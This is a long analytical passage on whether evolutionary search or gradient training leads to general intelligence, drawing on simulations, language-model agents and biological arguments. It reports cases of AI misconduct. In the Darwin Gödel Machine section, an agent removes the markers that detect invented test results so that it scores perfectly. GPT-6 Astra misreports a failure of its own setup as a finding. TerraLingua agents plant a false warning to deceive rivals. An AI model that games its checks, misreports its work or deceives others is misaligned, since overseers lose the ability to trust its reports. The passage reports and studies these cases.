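However, the agents improved through reinforcement learning, not evolution. They all shared one neural network, and a program adjusted its parameters to make successful actions more likely, so no variants competed to leave copies. The experiment therefore supports the premise that rivals and objects can push a learner towards more complicated behaviour, but not the premise that selection could produce the same behaviour with a feasible amount of computing.

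Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills carried over to five new tasks in the same kind of world. They trained the agents further on these tasks and compared them with agents that had learned by exploring and with agents that started from nothing. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks, two that required memory and navigation and one that involved moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse at counting hidden boxes than the agents that had learned by exploring.

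The remaining test was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games learned this slightly more slowly than agents with no experience. The experienced agents had learned to hide behind boxes without learning how to build shelters in general. Baker and colleagues suspect the skills were too entangled with the original game to use separately.

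### Records that outlast their makers

The other part of the premise about surroundings is technological and cultural. Animals leave things behind that change what later generations have to deal with and can learn from. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tests this with agents that each run on a language model and live on a grid where food is scarce. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or after 100 time steps, and it can spend energy to produce an offspring.

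Agents can also leave artifacts, which are pieces of text that stay on the grid for others to read, edit, move or destroy. Agents used some artifacts to mark paths, which later agents followed to find food. They used others to list food locations, propose rules for sharing energy or issue commands, which other agents then rejected in rival artifacts. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and its recorded reasoning shows that the warning was meant to keep other agents away.

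To measure the effect of artifacts, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write them but not read them. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs of at most 3,000 steps.

| Version | Steps the population lasted | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |

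When agents could read artifacts, they wrote more of them and built on earlier ones. In the standard version, the longest chains, in which each artifact derived from the one before, averaged 175 links. Agents also formed larger groups with more division of labour. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote so much that they neglected to eat and reproduce.

In *TerraLingua*, populations that could not read artifacts survived longer on average than those that could, perhaps because the agents had less text to deal with. This result matters most for selection, because in the cultural brain model knowledge spreads by helping those who have it survive. *TerraLingua* offers no evidence that its culture helped agents survive, although five runs per version are too few to rule it out.

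A separate language model compared each artifact with everything written earlier in the run and scored its novelty from 0 to 5. Most scored zero, and in the standard version only about 4 in 1,000 scored above 3. The long chains therefore consist mainly of small variations.

Evolution plays a minor role in this experiment. The language model inside the agents never changes, and only the numbers describing personality traits, such as openness and dominance, mutate. The agents can write, plan and cooperate from the first step because the model was trained on human writing. The experiment therefore shows something about how culture might accumulate among agents that are already capable, but very little about how such agents could evolve.

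### Why runs level off

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex forms. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "long sought but rarely instantiated". Researchers have proposed several explanations for its rarity, and the experiments provide some evidence for each.

One explanation is that the artificial worlds are too simple. *TerraLingua* attributes the stalling of older systems to "thin" worlds, in which organisms have little to discover or build on. In Avida, a program that performs all nine functions has none left to gain, though it can still become more efficient. Baker and colleagues expected no more than the six stages of hide-and-seek unless the game was changed, so even an arms race can stop producing new strategies. Najarro and colleagues hope that groups of language-model agents can avoid this by writing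 tools that others inherit and combine, which would make the world richer as the agents acted. That is a reasonable hope, but their approach again starts with agents that have learned from people.

If organisms can make their own world richer, perhaps evolution could start with a simple one. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their surroundings, as beavers do by building dams. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, tested a basic form of it in a system called Genesis. Its 512 agents live on a grid where two chemicals spread and react. They can move, stay still or secrete a chemical that changes their surroundings.

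The main experiments in Genesis have no fitness function, only physical limits such as an energy requirement that rises with genome length. In an earlier experiment, Sharma gradually removed a reward for acquiring energy, and 7 of 12 populations continued to evolve. But the measured variety of their behaviour levelled off at about the same value in all seven. Even these results depended on two mechanisms that Sharma designed. One adjusted the physical limits to keep enough agents alive, and the other brought back old genomes when novelty fell too low. Without either of them, more than 90 per cent of runs failed.

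Sharma then compared real secretion with a sham version, in which agents used the same energy to secrete but released no chemical into their surroundings. Each version had ten runs of 50,000 generations. The chemical built up in the real version but made no difference to evolution. The agents' actions were equally complex in both versions (0.068 on Sharma's scale), and the variety of behaviour did not grow in either.

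The sham control makes this a clean result, but only about one narrow kind of niche construction. A chemical trace is much simpler than a dam or a written record, and agents with three possible actions cannot do much with it. Still, the result counts against the idea that selection will produce growing complexity whenever organisms can alter their surroundings. It also suggests that running the same system for longer would not have helped, since there was no upward trend.

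### Changing how genomes work

Sharma suspected that the genomes were the obstacle. In the first versions, a genome directly specified the agent's behaviour as a string of symbols from a fixed set. The next version used a developmental encoding, in which the genome describes a procedure for generating the controller. One mutation can change many connections in a coordinated way, just as one change to the flipper in a Sims genome can alter all four flippers. Mutations can also add parts to the procedure, so there is no fixed limit on what a genome can describe.

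At the same time, Sharma began grouping similar genomes into species and having the members of each species share their fitness. This protects a new design from established rivals until further mutations have had time to improve it.

With both changes, genomes began to grow more complex. In tests with four starting populations over 5,000 generations, the real and sham versions also began to differ, which suggests that secretion may matter once genomes can use it. In another version, the environments evolved along with the agents, and controllers grew from about 52 units to 467. When Sharma limited controllers to 52 units, progress stopped after 1,200 generations and only 3 species remained, compared with 12 in the unlimited run.

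This is preliminary evidence that the encoding was part of the problem. Sharma changed the encoding and introduced species at the same time, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The later tests also all used a single starting population. The extra units may have contributed less than one would expect from their number. Sharma could remove 80 per cent of the connections in the large controller before performance suffered, and takes this to mean that many parts share the work. It could equally mean that most of the connections were unnecessary.

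The behaviour itself remained simple. Sharma measured how varied an agent's actions were, and the score rose from 0.073 to 0.301. An agent choosing between two actions would score 0.073 if it took the same one nearly 99 per cent of the time, and 0.301 if it did so about 91 per cent of the time.

A better encoding helps only if selection rewards the designs it makes possible. Sims's genomes could already grow without a fixed limit in 1994, but scoring creatures on swimming selects only for better swimmers.

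### How much the failures count against the argument

The remaining explanation, too little computing, is the hardest to test. Baker and colleagues found that agents reached the fourth stage of hide-and-seek when the program used batches of at least 32,000 short sequences of experience for each adjustment. With 16,000 or fewer, training never settled into a successful strategy. An experimenter who had tried only the smaller batches could easily have concluded that the game did not lead to tool use.

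Evolutionary experiments on computers are tiny compared with natural evolution. Each Avida population in the 2003 study executed about 10^10 instructions (3,600 programs running for 100,000 time units, at an average of 30 instructions per program per time unit). Cotra estimates that the evolution of animal nervous systems took 10^41 operations. Even if each Avida instruction took the computer a thousand operations, one run would be 28 orders of magnitude smaller. The failure of such a run to produce intelligence is therefore almost no evidence about what a search on evolution's scale would produce.

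The levelling off is stronger evidence, because it often happened before computing time ran out. More computing helps if it allows larger populations, richer worlds or more capable genomes. It helps much less once a population has exhausted what its world rewards. Besides faster machines, the premise about computers therefore requires a world and an encoding that keep selection working, and no experiment has yet identified such a world or encoding.

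Tierra and Avida show that mutation and selection work in software and can produce parasites and complicated functions. Zare (2026) goes far beyond this evidence in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, citing the two systems as confirmation that evolution works on computers "with the same creative force as on biological ones". Zare proposes replacing the usual training of AI models with populations of small programs that compete for energy and data. The proposal is a theoretical framework, and nobody has yet evolved the forms of intelligence it predicts.

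Zare also argues that programs could not cheat in such a world, because there would be no human goal to satisfy in the wrong way. That may be true by definition, but programs could still exploit mistakes in the world itself. Sims's creatures used errors in the physics, and OpenAI's seekers rode boxes in a way that would be impossible with real boxes. A population that can survive by exploiting such a flaw may not need intelligence.

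The most capable agents that evolved from scratch in these experiments could follow a light, sort two shapes or compare two strings of numbers. Evolutionary searches that use language models to write the variants can do much more, but they start with what those models learned from human writing. The hide-and-seek agents came closer to general intelligence than the evolved ones. They used tools, worked in teams and transferred some of what they had learned to new tasks, but they had to learn almost from scratch how to build a shelter around a cylinder.

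## What does the success of trained AI models show about the evolutionary route?

Developers trained the most capable AI systems of 2026 rather than evolving them. These systems are large neural networks trained first to predict human writing, then on tasks that a person or program could score. If such training is enough for general intelligence, selection on linked control loops is not necessary for it.

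### A forecast from 2023

In *The Atom of Intelligence*, Piekniewski put the chance of an intelligent being emerging from a machine that predicts text at "exactly zero". He argued that a truly intelligent system can control things in the outside world and cope with its complexity, and that a machine gets no practice at this from data that people have already selected and cut into pieces. He expected language models to be useful tools but mainstream AI research to reach a dead end. He preferred physical tests of intelligence, such as having a robot make coffee in a house it has never seen.

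In work on computers, the models have gone far beyond what he expected. They now finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable working for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long. Three months later, *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026) reported running Fable's successor for days on coding challenges. Running time is a poor measure of ability, though, because a model can also take days if it is slow.

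The Remote Labor Index is a better one. It consists of freelance projects that a professional has already completed, such as a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different centre stone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a model succeeds only if its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026 (Import AI newsletter, 2026). That is fast progress, but the best model still fell short of the professional standard on about five projects in six.

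The most striking case is in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are spaced. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

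Claude did this through months of repeated work under expert guidance, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results needed much less guidance. Most of the 377 that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a proof gives people no insight, and they would not call it a proof. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics. If intelligence is measured by behaviour, finding a valid proof counts as intelligent behaviour whether or not anybody understands the proof.

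The models are much less reliable at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

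*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same test. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered leaves those they tend to fail, so "none on any task" makes the models look somewhat weaker than they are.

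Piekniewski's forecast of "exactly zero" was wrong about work on computers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Piekniewski could reply that his standard was control of the physical world, but that defends the forecast only for robots. The reply also fits badly with his claim in the same essay that prediction and control are equivalent, because a predictor is a controller that keeps its prediction close to the incoming signal. On that view, a machine that predicts text is already an unusual kind of controller.

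His better reply is that the models of 2026 are trained to do more than predict text. How much this helps his case depends on what each stage of training contributes.

### How developers train the models

Training begins with random parameters, so the network's first predictions are worthless. The computer feeds it human writing, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). If it gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its error is

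−ln p

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1, so the error is 2.3. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters slightly. If the probability rises to 0.2, the error falls to 1.6. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Training on this narrow target can lead to broad abilities because predicting the next line of a proof is easier for a network that contains information about mathematics, and predicting the next line of a quarrel is easier for one that contains information about people.

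Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains why these networks have many more parameters than they strictly need. Gradient descent can reach a plateau where small changes no longer reduce the error, and the extra parameters give it more ways to escape. Selection can similarly get stuck at local optima.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists alongside the first stage, called pre-training, as a source of the model's abilities. In one common method, the model attempts the same mathematics problem eight times, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The computer then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the right attempts more probable and the steps in the wrong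 ones less probable, in proportion to those differences.

This stage resembles evolution because attempts vary at random and whatever succeeds becomes more common. Like a fitness function, it gives one score to a whole attempt, and a score that only marks the answer right or wrong carries at most one bit. If all eight attempts fail, none scores above average and the model doesn't change, so this kind of training can only improve a model that already succeeds occasionally. The Avida populations that earned energy only for EQU failed for the same reason.

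Reinforcement learning works on difficult problems only because pre-training on text prediction has already made occasional success likely. Its results are therefore not a defense of Piekniewski's forecast.

### Training and selection compared

| | Natural selection | Predicting text | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes, through mutation and recombination | Nothing needs to vary at random, because the computer adjusts one network step by step | The attempts that one network makes |
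| What guides the change | How many offspring survive and reproduce | The error on each word, traced back to every parameter | A score for each attempt, traced back to every parameter |
| Where the knowledge comes from | Surroundings in which some variants leave more offspring | Human writing | The tasks and their scores, added to what the model learned from writing |

Evolution and model training differ most in where the knowledge comes from. A lineage can acquire an inborn fear of snakes only if snakes kill some of its members, whereas a model can learn that snakes are dangerous from a sentence, because people have already been bitten and recorded what happened.

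Zare attributes several lasting faults in today's models to gradient descent. It can improve only what the error measures, which is always a stand-in for what people want. Models therefore guess confidently when they lack an answer, flatter their users and exploit flaws in the scoring. The problem with stand-ins is real, but gradients don't cause it, since Sims's evolved creatures also exploited flaws in their tests.

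Erden raises a different problem, which Zare also mentions. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once people start using it, and training it on something new tends to destroy what it learned before. A household robot, for instance, would need to learn the layout of each new kitchen without forgetting how to cook. Mixing old examples into the new training prevents this forgetting, but the number of old examples grows with experience. Current models partly avoid the problem by keeping recent information in the text they are working on, but the network does not permanently retain it. Animals are clearly better at learning throughout life. But selection over generations has a similar fault, since lineages also lose abilities they no longer use, as cave fish have lost their eyes.

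### Selection with a language model writing the variants

Developers still use selection, but they now apply it to systems that are already trained. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A person supplies a starting program and a fitness function, and a language model replaces random mutation.

One of its problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A cycle might go like this:

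1. The starting program arranges 25 equal circles in a five-by-five grid, each with a radius of 0.1, and puts a small one in a gap. The radii add up to 2.54.
2. AlphaEvolve puts this program into a prompt, along with its score and a few other programs that did well, and asks the language model for an improvement.
3. The model rewrites part of the code, perhaps so that the circles can differ in size and push one another into place.
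4. The fitness function runs the new program. If any circles overlap, the program fails. If the total is 2.60, it joins the collection.
5. AlphaEvolve picks another parent from the collection, which keeps some unusual programs as well as the highest scorers, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve eventually reached 2.635, beating the previous record of 2.634. Small gains like this are typical. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried the system on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results, so the achievement is mostly that the system covered so many areas at once. He also found that it worked better when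 the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this". Encouragement would have no effect on random mutation, but AlphaEvolve's variants come from a model trained on human writing.

Selection did contribute something. DeepMind's researchers got worse results when they removed the evolutionary part and gave the language model the same starting program each time.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection acts on the agent itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. In each cycle, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. It uses that agent's record on failed tasks to choose a change, such as a better tool for editing files, and the agent makes the change to its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks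 and enters the archive if it still works.

After 80 cycles, the success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, much as the path to EQU in Avida went through a harmful mutation. One agent cheated. Its task was to stop inventing the results of tests it had never run, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

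Selection improved the tools and instructions around the language model, while the model itself stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows how much of the model's ability a crude agent leaves unused, but it does not show selection creating that ability.

### Evolution strategies on large models

Evolution strategies do change the model's parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this older method to language models with billions of parameters. The computer makes N slightly different copies of the model by adding random noise to its parameters, tests each copy, and moves the original towards the noise that worked. If θ stands for the parameters, ε for the noise added to copy i, and z for that copy's score (measured in standard deviations above or below the average), the update is

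θ_new = θ + (α/N) × (z₁ε₁ + z₂ε₂ + … + z_Nε_N)

where α sets the size of the step. The size of the noise is a separate setting, σ, so each copy's parameters are θ + σε.

Suppose there is a single parameter, θ, with a value of 2, that σ and α are both 0.1, and that the four noise values are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. The copies then have parameters of 2.1, 1.9, 2.05 and 1.95. If they score 7, 3, 6 and 4, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the z values are 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63. Multiplying each z value by its noise value and adding the results gives 3.16. A quarter of that, times 0.1, is 0.08, so the parameter moves to 2.08, towards the copies that scored well. Unlike in nature, no copy survives. The method uses their scores only to choose a direction, which amounts to estimating a gradient by trial and error.

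Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per step. In one test, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 65 from 3, 5 and 20. Their method raised the share of puzzles that a three-billion-parameter model solved from 10 per cent to about 60 per cent, a better result than they got with the standard reinforcement learning methods they tried.

Surprisingly, 30 scores can guide changes to billions of parameters. A plausible explanation is that a trained model already contains most of what a new task requires, so many different small changes will improve it. If the parameters were random, the method would fail at the first step because all 30 copies would produce gibberish and score zero. Every score would equal the average, so the formula would give no direction to move in.

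AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine also depend on earlier training, because they use a trained language model to produce variants. Most random edits to a program break it, while a language model usually proposes edits that at least make sense. The experiments with self-copying programs showed a similar effect on a small scale. Mutation found a replicator hundreds of times faster once the researchers had chosen suitable bytes. In the newer systems, the model learned which changes are suitable by training on code that people wrote.

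### Two ways to read the success of trained models

One reading of the trained models' success is that broad ability does not require evolved control loops, so the evolutionary route is unnecessary. Nobody gave the models a body temperature to regulate or a hunger to satisfy, and no stage of training built small regulators and then linked them into larger ones. Animal intelligence may still consist of linked control loops, but machines evidently do not have to acquire their abilities by evolving them.

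Trained models can still use control loops. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error messages and edits the code until the errors are gone fits the definition exactly, with the number of errors as the quantity and zero as the target. Engineers designed that loop, and its design can matter a good deal. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports a large gap between scores on two versions of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software connecting it to the games, while OpenAI reports 99.9 per cent with custom software.

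The other reading is that the models inherited their abilities from human writing, which comes from evolved brains and cumulative culture and contains methods of reasoning as well as facts. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument behind the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The amount of computation also fits this reading, since even the largest known training run used a tiny fraction of what Cotra estimates for evolution. Gradient descent makes better use of each test than selection does, but part of the difference must come from starting with what evolved brains had already worked out and written down.

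Trained models do more than repeat what they read, though they started from a point that people had already reached. No training set contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a program like Lean can tell a model whether a new step is valid, which gives it information that no person ever wrote down. Some versions of the inheritance reading therefore go too far, such as Erden's argument that no model can learn from data missing from its training set and that this prevents AI from expanding knowledge.

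Both readings can be right, because one is about what a finished system must contain and the other is about where its abilities came from. On either reading, today's models gained their abilities without a rerun of evolution. Inheriting abilities from human writing is no drawback for an engineer, since the writing already exists. But if the models did inherit their abilities this way, they are poor evidence that a machine could become intelligent in a world without people, as anyone who starts a search from simple programs hopes it could.

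The models also affect the argument from problem difficulty, which Shulman and Bostrom noted needs some independent reason to think engineers understand intelligence well enough to build it. Developers turned out to need less understanding than that suggests, because they could train a network on the products of intelligence without being able to explain how it works. This supports the argument's conclusion that engineers can build intelligent machines. It gives little support to inferring that conclusion from how hard the problem was for evolution, since evolution had no such examples to learn from.

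### What would separate the two readings

High scores on unfamiliar tasks are not enough, because what a model has learned from human writing can still help it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are new to the model, but people designed them, and a model that has read about objects, obstacles and goals starts with useful expectations.

A more informative experiment would withhold part of what people know. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1900, give it a proof checker and a simulated laboratory, and see how much of the next century's mathematics and physics it could find. The more it found, the more credit the training method would deserve for the success of current models, relative to the knowledge they inherit from people. Later knowledge would be hard to keep out, because a single misdated document could give away an answer. The old texts also come from people with evolved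 brains and a long culture, so the experiment could show how much the withheld knowledge matters but not whether a machine could succeed without any human inheritance.

To show that broad ability can arise without human teachers, a model would have to learn with no human data. This has worked in narrow settings. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest programs of the time. But these games have exact rules and a clear winner, and skill at them doesn't transfer to tasks like building a shelter. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned in a richer world, also without human examples, but their skills carried over poorly to new tasks. A network trained only in simulated worlds would be stronger evidence if it could handle many unfamiliar kinds of problem. If it had learned by gradient descent, it would also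 show that selection is not the only way to produce broad ability.

The premise about loops needs a different test, because a model could inherit its knowledge from people and still organise it in its own way. Researchers would have to search trained networks for mechanisms that hold some internal quantity near a target, and check whether some of them set the targets of others. If such mechanisms appeared in many separately trained networks, and disabling them damaged a wide range of abilities, linked control loops might be necessary for general intelligence however it arises. Erden considers the internal structure of these networks incomprehensible with current methods, so failing to find such loops would currently be weak evidence that they are absent.

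## Does intelligence need a living body?

Today's AI models prove theorems and write software without a body, but every animal that evolved intelligence has one. People who think a body matters often give several reasons at once: cells regulate themselves with fewer resources than computers could, living things have purposes of their own, and the physical world is harder to deal with than text. The first reason is compatible with machines being intelligent, but the second, in its strongest version, rules that out. The third concerns how soon machines will cope with the physical world.

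### Physics that does some of the work

In *The Atom of Intelligence*, Piekniewski contrasts a control loop in a cell with one in a computer program. In the program, the gain is a number, and an engineer can multiply it by a million or add another loop with no visible penalty. A cell's loop is a physical process that constantly uses energy, so the cell cannot sustain many of them, and each has to work despite noise. However, physical relaxation, the tendency of physical systems to settle into a stable state unaided, does some of the cell's work.

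A metal rod with one hot end, for example, evens out its own temperature. A simple program to simulate this might divide the rod into 100 pieces and repeatedly replace each piece's temperature with the average of its neighbours'. It needs about 9,000 rounds, or nearly a million updates, to shrink the differences to 1 per cent of their original size. The computer also uses energy to hold every 0 and 1 steady against physical noise, so that a program always gives the same result.

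Engineers can avoid some of these burdens. A program that controls the rod's temperature can read a thermometer instead of simulating the rod. Engineers can also rely on physical processes for part of the task, as Pezzulo and Levin recommend.

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, makes a related argument about learning. In an organism, cells, organs and the whole body all adapt to new conditions. An AI model adapts, but the chips and software it runs on stay fixed. Bennett proves, within his own mathematical framework, that the lower levels of a system limit how well the upper levels can adapt. He concludes that organisms are more intelligent, but he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system adapts. If intelligence instead means reaching many kinds of goals, needing more examples and electricity to reach them does not make a machine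 less intelligent.

Piekniewski also points out that a supercomputer simulating nuclear fusion will not turn into a power plant. That is true, but a controller only has to produce the right signals, not energy. A simulated thermostat warms nothing by itself, but it keeps a real room at 20 degrees once it is connected to a thermometer and a heater, as digital thermostats do in many homes.

Piekniewski accepts that a digital computer might be intelligent and objects only to its energy use. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. That difference matters much more to someone who wants to evolve billions of artificial brains than to a company that wants one capable model.

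### Goals and unforeseen uses

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible in "the current algorithmic frame" of AI research. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism makes and maintains itself, so it has needs, and therefore goals of its own.
2. Having goals lets it recognise affordances and discover new ones.
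3. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
4. An algorithm can work only with what its programmers defined, explicitly or implicitly, and with what follows from that.
5. Algorithms therefore cannot discover new uses as organisms do, and general intelligence requires this ability.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains self-maintenance with the example of a cell. The cell's enzymes are proteins, which work only if they fold correctly, and this requires the right chemical conditions. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain those conditions, and the pumps are also proteins, which the enzymes help make. Each part exists because of the others. A thermostat, by contrast, regulates a room's temperature but makes none of its own parts. Bacteria also maintain themselves this way, as cells do, so the argument does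 not depend on consciousness.

Roli and colleagues illustrate unforeseen uses with a car's engine block. It can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, and a person can crack a coconut on one of its corners. Someone who knows that it can hold down paper cannot infer from this that it can open coconuts.

They then imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only this engine block. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and record that it is hard and sharp. But it would not know that these properties matter for opening the coconut, while the block's ability to move left does not. They think the robot can succeed only by luck if the solution takes several steps and none brings visible progress.

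The step about algorithms is the weakest. A programmer can give the robot some movements, a camera and a way to tell whether the coconut is open, without listing the uses of an engine block. If the robot can make 10 movements with each of 20 objects, it has 200 single actions and 8 million sequences of three, and nobody has to work out beforehand which of them open coconuts. The robot can discover that the block's corner is hard by hitting something against it. Roli and colleagues would call this a new combination of things already defined, but by that standard a crow that bends a wire into a hook has also only combined movements its muscles could already make.

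Searching 8 million sequences without any sign of progress is a serious problem, similar to the one that Avida populations failed to overcome when they earned energy only for EQU. But it makes success difficult, not impossible, and animals face it too. Roli and colleagues say that crows solve such problems through "meaning-making", but do not explain how that shortens the search.

A world model is one way to shorten the search. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) treats learned affordances as predictions of what will change if the robot acts. A robot that had learned from other objects that hard edges break brittle shells would have a reason to try the corner of the block first. Roli and colleagues accept that a program with this rule could find the solution, but they assume somebody must supply the rule in advance.

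They also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model can capture everything an organism might do. They grant that programs may reproduce some, "maybe even most", of an organism's behaviours. A machine that lacked the others could still be generally intelligent unless general intelligence requires some of them, and Rosen's argument does not show that it does.

The forum post *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* makes a shorter objection. Roli and colleagues say that an AI system's actions do not come from the history of its internal organisation, but the post argues that a language model's trained parameters are such a history. This is a fair answer to that statement, but not to the claim about goals, because the parameters do nothing to keep the model in existence.

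In his own paper, Jaeger is a little more cautious, calling true general intelligence "extremely unlikely" with current methods. He accepts that programs may outdo people at specific tasks, but he calls this mimicry and thinks putting the software into a robot would not change that. If intelligence is judged by behaviour, mimicry that succeeded in every unfamiliar setting would be general intelligence, so his objection becomes a prediction that the mimicry will fail somewhere.

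Roli and colleagues similarly predict that artificial evolution in systems like Avida will always stop producing anything truly new, because the programs can gain energy only from sources that researchers defined. The systems built so far have levelled off as predicted, but this could also be because their worlds were too simple or their genomes too limited. Energy limits and the risk of deletion, which engineers can easily build into an artificial world, have not been enough to prevent the levelling off. One simulation that kept producing new kinds of organism would be strong evidence against Roli and colleagues' prediction.

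### Is life itself a computation?

In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas rejects the contrast between organisms and programs. He considers DNA to be literally a program, and describes the ribosomes that build proteins as tiny computers that work in parallel and somewhat at random. They still count as computers because many ordinary algorithms also depend on randomness. *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, summarises his position as the view that the right code is all it takes to create intelligence.

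His main example is a self-copying machine that the mathematician John von Neumann designed on paper. It consists of simple cells on a grid, each of which changes according to its neighbours. Some cells form a tape of instructions, and others read the tape and build a copy of the whole machine. Researchers first ran it successfully on a computer in 1994. The machine had 6,329 cells and a tape of another 145,315, and it took 63 billion time steps to copy itself.

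This shows that a pattern can copy itself using only fixed rules, and Jaeger agrees that programs can emulate self-production. They disagree about what the emulation amounts to. The copy exists only on a simulated grid, while the computer that runs it still depends on people for chips and electricity. Agüera y Arcas relies on the theorem that any general-purpose computer can emulate any other, but the theorem does not cover speed, and he admits that emulation may be "glacially slow". His reply therefore does not answer Piekniewski's point about efficiency.

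Jaeger argues in *The Cyborg Myth* that a computer could not physically make itself even if its software controlled a chip factory. Other machines would have to make the factory's machines, and still others would have to make those, until people stepped in. But a cell does not start from nothing either, since it inherits working machinery from its parent. A factory whose machines could replace one another would need outside help only at the beginning.

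Nobody has built such a factory. Jaeger thinks metal and silicon are probably too rigid for living organisation, although he allows that chemistries very different from ours might support it. This is a good argument that present computers are not alive, but it doesn't settle whether a machine has to be alive to be intelligent.

Some software can already maintain part of its own organisation. *Dalek* (2026) describes a system of software agents that its designers tested by killing processes and deleting records. The system recovered lost members and reproduced into a third generation. But its tasks and the general-purpose AI model it relies on still come from outside.

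### A robot that manages its own battery

Suppose a delivery robot has a battery that holds 500 watt-hours, motors that use 200 watts and a processor that uses 50, so it can travel for two hours. It needs 50 watt-hours to return to its charger from 12 minutes away, and 125 from half an hour away. One control loop can compare the remaining charge with a target and send the robot home in time, while another raises the target as the robot moves further away.

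The robot meets much of Piekniewski's physical objection. It has noisy sensors and a limited supply of energy, which its own computing draws on. If it stands still for an hour to plan a route, the processor uses 50 watt-hours, as much as 12 minutes of travel. Piekniewski complains that programmers rarely make a program deal with the resources it uses, but this robot's program has to. The robot's chip may still be far less efficient than a brain.

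The biological objection depends on why the robot keeps its battery charged.

| Version of the robot | What happens when it cannot recharge | Where the goal of staying charged comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot | It stops until someone charges it | Its designer |
| Robot with a deletion rule | It permanently loses its software and memory | Its designer, who also chose the penalty |
| Robot from an evolving population | Its design leaves fewer copies | Selection among earlier robots |
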